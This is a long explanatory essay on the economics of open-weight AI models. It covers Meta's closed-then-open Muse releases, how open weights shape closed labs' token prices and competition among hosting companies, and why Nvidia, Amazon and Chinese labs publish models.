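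That seems too strong. Meta's own projects were already competing for chips in 2024, when it stopped training a smaller Llama model early, partly to free chips for Llama 4. Meta has since opened an API for outside developers to use its models and released a coding product called Muse Code, so it now has some of the customers that Thompson said it lacked.

Scarce chips could still be a reason to publish weights. Meta lists Together AI, Fireworks and several other companies that host Muse Spark Open on computers Meta doesn't have to supply, so it can reach developers without taking capacity from its own products. But more demand for chips raises their price for every buyer, and Meta is one of the biggest.

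### Why not leave it to others?

In the earlier example, the seller of A would pay up to 20 to make M free. If somebody else already gives M away, the seller doesn't need to pay anything. By 2026 Chinese labs were publishing strong models, and Lambert writes that without that week's releases from Meta and the start-up Reflection, more than 20 of them would have beaten the best Western open model. He places Muse Spark Open behind two Chinese models that came out in July and August. If buyers treated all open models as interchangeable, releasing one that wasn't the best would barely affect prices.

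But Lambert finds that Western open models get "astonishingly more adoption" than Chinese ones of the same size and ability. The supply of Chinese models might also not last. In *Meta's Open Weight Whiplash*, Siegler points out that Chinese labs were already changing their terms, and that Washington's hostility to China made it uncertain whether American companies could keep using Chinese models. Meta might reasonably pay for a second source of open models.

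The case that Meta needs to own the standard is harder to make. In his 2024 letter, Zuckerberg relied on outsiders building tools around Llama, but the blog post *Open Weight Durability* argues that this benefit was real a few years ago and has since weakened.

Politics gives Meta a more specific reason to publish its own model, since it gets no credit in Washington for one that a Chinese company published. Nolan reports that Zuckerberg opposed restricting foreign open models and asked the government to remove obstacles for American ones. Nolan also suggests that openness gives Meta an argument for government support. Hobart's 2024 list of motives included goodwill from regulators. He was thinking of antitrust, but of the motives he listed, this one best explains why Meta would publish its own model when free ones were already available.

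### What would have predicted both moves?

Almost any motive can explain a single one of Meta's decisions, but it is harder to find one that would have led someone in 2025 to expect both a closed model in April 2026 and a return to open weights in August.

| Explanation | Closed in April? | Open again in August? |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap content makes curation more valuable | No, Meta's feeds needed content as much as ever | Yes, but with no reason for the timing |
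| A free model weakens rival labs | No, this was the month Thompson urged Meta to publish | Yes |
| Other companies already supply free models | Yes | No, the supply had grown |
| Zuckerberg believes in openness | Only if safety required an exception | Yes |
| Meta keeps the model its products rely on and gives away others | Yes | Partly, it predicts which models but not when |

The last explanation fits best. It comes from Zuckerberg's remarks in April 2024, when he said the decision would be harder if the model became more of the product. Mowshowitz noted at the time that Meta doesn't open-source its products, and concluded that Zuckerberg's commitment to openness was large but limited. By 2026 Meta was building its assistant and smart glasses around Muse. It kept the newest version for itself, and released a small model and then an older large one. The fit is imperfect because Muse Spark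 1.2 was still Meta's best available model when Zuckerberg promised to open it.

Siegler explains the timing better. He argues that Meta closed its models when closed labs seemed to have won, and returned to openness once Chinese models had come close to the frontier and American companies were worrying about the cost of AI. He wrote this after the August announcement, so he could fit his explanation to what had already happened. But he also guessed that Meta would keep its next frontier model closed if it was good enough, and use it to train a model it could give away. Meta has so far kept Muse Wonder closed, as he guessed. If Meta published Muse Wonder's weights while it was still the company's best model, that would count against both Siegler's account and the one based on Zuckerberg's remarks.

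## What have open weights done to closed labs' prices and to competition?

Giving models away commoditizes AI only if it forces closed labs to charge less. In 2026 OpenAI charged much less for a small model, but Anthropic and Google raised the prices of their best models. So did DeepSeek, the Chinese lab best known for cheap open-weight models.

### Competition among hosts

AI companies charge by the token, a small unit of text such as a word or punctuation mark. Input tokens, which the model reads, cost less than the output tokens it writes. In *Inference Market (and Micro) Structure*, the investment firm Galaxy compares the companies that host open-weight models to market makers, the traders who constantly quote prices on an exchange. It compares the exchange to a marketplace such as OpenRouter, which takes a 5.5% fee for matching customers with hosts.

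Because any host can sell the same model, a lab that publishes its weights loses control of the price. In early September, DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* listed V4 Flash at $0.66 per million output tokens, or $1.32 at busy times. Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* reports that a hosting company charges $0.18 for the same model. On 10 September, DeepSeek replaced V4 Flash with V4.1 Flash, for which it charges $0.60 off-peak. LLM Gateway's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* lists offers from $0.30.

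Hosts of the same model also compete on speed. When SemiAnalysis compared sellers of DeepSeek's R1 model in May 2025, some charged about the same as DeepSeek and responded much sooner. Microsoft charged 2.5 times as much as DeepSeek and cut the wait by 25 seconds.

This competition limits what a closed lab can charge for equal quality, though not how much more buyers will pay for better work. But hosts can only push the price down to cost if they have enough chips to take each other's customers. Lambert (2026), in *Open-source AI without Jensen*, says they don't, because Anthropic and OpenAI are buying so much capacity that hosting start-ups struggle to get chips. He sees "little margin competition on open-weight models" as a result. Doubleword charges $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot. That is 83 times its price for V4 Flash, although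 K3 has only about ten times as many parameters. Parameter counts are only a rough guide to running costs, but the gap suggests that competition hasn't pushed K3's price down to cost.

In May 2026, DeepSeek made permanent a 75% cut to the price of its larger V4 Pro model, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut* (2026). But in August it raised the price of V4 Flash output from $0.28 to $0.66 off-peak and $1.32 at peak. DeepSeek said it wanted "to allocate resources more reasonably", Rai reported in *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (2026). Customer demand held up, according to the research firm Sacra. More customers would probably have left if other hosts had had plenty of spare chips.

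### Cuts at the bottom, rises at the top

The table compares prices per million tokens. The price for Fable comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the price for OpenAI's Luna from Tunguz's *There's not enough AI*, and the price for DeepSeek from a Yotta Labs guide (2026).

| Model | Weights | Input | Output | Output price relative to V4.1 Flash off-peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | $8.00 | $40.00 | 67 times |
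| Kimi K3, hosted by Doubleword | Open | $3.00 | $15.00 | 25 times |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, from 30 July | Closed | $0.20 | $1.20 | 2 times |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, peak | Open | $0.30 | $1.20 | 2 times |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | Open | $0.15 | $0.60 | 1 |

Cheap open and closed models now cost almost the same. Until 30 July, output from OpenAI's Luna cost $6, about 21 times as much as output from DeepSeek's V4 Flash. OpenAI then cut its price by 80%, and DeepSeek raised its own two weeks later. Luna, the closed model, is now cheaper at busy times because its input costs less. The two may not be equally good, but price is no longer much of a reason to choose one over the other.

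Closed labs first raised prices for their leading models. Anthropic launched Fable 5 at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of its earlier Opus 4.8, as Emergent's *Claude Fable 5 Pricing* shows. Tomasz Tunguz, a venture capitalist, calculates that the output price of Google's leading Gemini model rose from $1.50 to $12 over four generations. Anthropic has since cut Fable's price by 20%, to $40.

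The cut was larger for customers who run agents, which reread the same long documents and code many times. Labs charge less for input they recently processed and stored, and Anthropic's price for this fell from $1.00 per million tokens with Fable 5 to $0.20 with Fable 5.2. Excluding the charge for storing text, a job with 10 million stored input tokens, 500,000 new ones and 200,000 output tokens would cost $25 with Fable 5 and $14 with Fable 5.2, or 44% less. The same job would cost about 23 cents off-peak with V4.1 Flash.

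A customer might still sensibly choose Fable. If a failed job wastes an hour of a programmer's time, worth $100, the extra $13.77 is worth paying once Fable succeeds about 14 percentage points more often. For a job where failure costs only a few cents, such as sorting routine emails, Fable would never be worth the extra money.

This pattern is consistent with open models limiting the price of ordinary models but not of the best ones, though it doesn't prove that open models caused the cuts. OpenAI cut Luna's price one day before DeepSeek released a better V4 Flash, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, in a month when several competitors were cutting prices. Tunguz attributed the cut to either an attempt to win customers or a breakthrough in costs. Fable also has closed rivals. In Anthropic's own comparison, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beats Fable 5.2 by 53.9% to 51.4% on a test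 of business workflows.

Meta was also not the main source of cheap open models by then. In early 2025, The Obsolete Newsletter argued that DeepSeek had made life harder for American AI companies. One reader replied that Meta was the more credible threat to their margins because DeepSeek might not get enough chips. But the reader admitted that DeepSeek's V3 had already made the largest Llama 3 model mostly obsolete. In 2026, the cheapest strong models came from China.

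### How large is the quality gap?

From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones, according to the research group Epoch AI. The gap was 8 points on its index of model ability, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in October that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months.

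These averages may overstate how well open models perform. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert finds closed models more robust than open ones with similar scores, and thinks Chinese labs concentrate a little more on benchmarks. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis introduced a harder set of tests in October, eight closed models beat Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the top open-weight model on the firm's Progress Index on 3 December, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Lambert also warns that the new tests might not cover the repetitive work for which open models are most useful.

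A new ability stays scarce for only about half a year before someone gives away a model that has it, and the ability soon becomes cheap. A closed lab can still charge for its newest ability as long as it keeps producing new ones. Open weights thus make a closed lab's pricing power depend on continued spending, and a lab that stopped training better models would lose most of that power within a year.

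### Does replacing a model get harder?

In July 2024, Hobart argued in The Diff that customers might not leave even when a cheaper model caught up, because replacing a model gets harder for an organisation as the model takes on better-paid work. If the model does what an intern could do, switching to Claude just means typing the instructions into a different window. It is harder to decide which parts of a lawyer's or investment banker's job should change, and what those people should do instead. He concluded that the "dollar retention rate", the share of existing customers' spending that a seller keeps over time, would rise for models, and would rise faster if new releases slowed.

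However, much of this cost seems to come when a company first gives work to a model. Once it has rearranged a lawyer's job around AI, it may be able to switch to another capable model without rearranging the job again. Software called a router can also send each request to whichever model suits it, and Tunguz expects routers to become the strategic layer between buyers and models. New releases didn't slow down in 2026, and Anthropic alone went through three versions of Fable.

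The argument also applies to open models. In his newsletter, Interconnects, Lambert says he expects companies to find an open model good enough for a task and then leave it in place, because setting it up costs so much. Open weights make this easier. DeepSeek has retired V4 Flash, but a company with the weights can run exactly the same model for years. The investment firm Activant Capital says that Baseten, a hosting company, has seen customers leave closed models because of prices and usage limits, and because they couldn't own the weights or check how a model had changed.

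Large American companies have made this switch, too. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House of Representatives committees reported that American firms were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, easy to customise and worked well. Their examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor (The Record, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*). The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They had a political reason to stress the danger, but if they are right, the effect Hobart describes will help Chinese labs keep American users. Those users may not bring the labs revenue, since they can run the models themselves.

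### What Hobart has said since

Hobart returned to open models in January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 alarmed investors. *The New National Champions* (Hobart, 2025), the 27 January issue of The Diff, had an item on "Open Source AI". Three days later, *Test-Time Compute Scaling Drives the AI Jevons Paradox* (Hobart, 2025) had items on openness and on price discrimination (charging customers different prices according to what they will pay).

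A lab's revenue could rise while its prices fall if customers respond to cheaper tokens by buying many more of them. They may do this if models produce better answers when they use more test-time compute, the computing a model does while working on an answer. This would be an example of the Jevons paradox, in which people may use more of a resource in total when they learn to use it more efficiently.

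In *E61*, a podcast episode from that week, Hobart and Torenberg (2025) discussed DeepSeek's effect on the market. According to the show notes, DeepSeek achieved impressive results with limited resources, but American companies still had better hardware and more talent, and could catch up by investing more.

On the technology talk show TBPN in November 2025, Hobart doubted that the world needed 50 general models near the frontier, according to a summary in TBPN Digest's *Byrne Hobart* (2025). He expected many narrow models instead, such as one that writes only the programming language Rust, with a coordinating layer that assigns each task to the right model. In one example, an agent that knows French tax law negotiates a merger with an agent that knows American tax law.

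If that happens, the 2024 retention argument would probably apply more to the coordinating layer than to the models. A customer might hardly notice when the layer replaced one Rust model with another, so the makers of narrow models would have little pricing power, while whoever controlled the layer could have a lot.

### Lasting premium or commodity?

Lambert argued in Interconnects in June 2026 that closed labs can keep charging a premium. He thinks people who use coding agents for their work will always pay for the best one rather than use one that is good enough, and says he would pay $2,000 a month himself. Closed labs can also design the model, its software and the computers that run it to work together, while an open model has to run in many different places. He compares the best closed models to the iPhone, which people buy to avoid small annoyances even though Android phones cost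 less.

Lambert nevertheless expects open models to become the larger business overall. Hosting, customisation and the models themselves would each have competing suppliers, so the money would be spread over many companies and prices would fall to commodity levels. He also expects the closed labs' sales to outside developers to decline, because the labs will delay offering those developers their best models. The delay would save computing capacity and make it harder for rivals to train on the models' output.

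The opposing view is that the premium will disappear because prices fall so fast. Dubach, in *AI Models Are the New Rebar*, cites Epoch AI's finding that the price of a given level of performance falls by a median of 50-fold a year, and by 9-fold to 900-fold depending on the task. His example is GPT-4's performance on difficult science questions, which cost $30 per million input tokens in 2023 and now costs less than $0.10. But a 300-fold fall over three years is less than 7-fold a year, which is below Epoch's range. Both rates are large, but they describe the price of an old ability, and Lambert's coding-agent users are paying for new ones.

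Activant Capital's data fit both views. Open models processed the most tokens on OpenRouter over a recent 30-day period, while revenue was concentrated in closed models. The price gap can explain this. If 90% of tokens cost $0.60 per million and the other 10% cost $40 per million, the expensive ones bring in 88% of the revenue. OpenRouter's customers are also unusually willing to compare prices, so open models probably have a smaller share of the whole market than of OpenRouter's traffic.

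Investors seem to expect closed labs to stay profitable. In August, Rai reported that DeepSeek's low prices had raised doubts about OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans to go public. Anthropic went public on 19 November, selling about $81 billion of shares at $83 each in the largest initial offering on record. The first day's trading valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion (Associated Press, 2026, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*). The shares fell below the offering price within a week, but by 4 December Fortune put them about 45% above it, implying a value of around $2.2 trillion. Lambert had expected Anthropic to be worth $2 trillion to $10 trillion in five to ten years.

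A share price this volatile is weak evidence about any one cause. Investors could be betting on very large sales at modest margins, which wouldn't require much pricing power. But they evidently don't expect free models to take most of the business.

### Who else gains from free models?

The complement argument fits Nvidia best, because every model needs chips and Nvidia sells them. Nvidia publishes its own Nemotron models, including training data and code. In *Teaching Everyone to Fish for Tokens* (August 2026), Lambert wrote that Nvidia wants companies to build their own models instead of buying from Anthropic or OpenAI.

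When chips are sold out, free models can't do much to increase the number Nvidia sells. Lambert gives a better reason for Nvidia to support open models. A few dominant labs could design their own chips and reduce Nvidia's profits, while many smaller customers would have less bargaining power and fewer alternatives. But Nvidia's commitment may have depended on Jensen Huang, the chief executive who resigned in November. Lambert thinks the funding Huang provided for open models will very likely end.

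Cloud companies are in a similar position because they rent out computers. Amazon, which also designs chips, released an open-weight model called Ergo on 1 December. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Podcast #21*, place it about six months behind the best closed models, whereas the gap for American open models had usually been eight or nine months. Amazon's chief executive had told investors that customers wanted a good open model and were worried about depending on China.

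Amazon's case is more complicated because it also sells access to Claude through its cloud, so it can profit from closed models. Ergo's licence also requires some users to share revenue, which discourages the cheap hosting that would make Ergo a commodity. Florian Brand, who works at the AI company Prime Intellect, doubts that this revenue will matter enough to a company of Amazon's size to justify the legal trouble for it and its customers.

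DeepSeek and Moonshot fit the argument badly, because they sell access to the models they give away. Stability AI was in the same position when it commoditized its own product. Lambert suggests that Chinese labs have another motive, the need to be seen keeping up with the frontier so they can raise money and attract users. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, the computer scientist Yoav Artzi adds Chinese industrial policy as a likely factor, but warns that any such inference is partly speculation. Neither motive guarantees a permanent supply of open models. DeepSeek is preparing to sell shares to the public, and its new investors may want it to earn more from its models.

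Like Amazon, Alibaba has a large cloud business and so should gain from free models, and it has published many Qwen models. But it kept the weights of its most advanced one, Qwen4-Max, private when it launched the model in mid-November, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Meta had made the same choice with Muse Wonder a month earlier. Selling a complement to models, such as cloud computing, may give a company a good reason to publish capable ones, but that reason evidently doesn't always outweigh the value of keeping its best model private.
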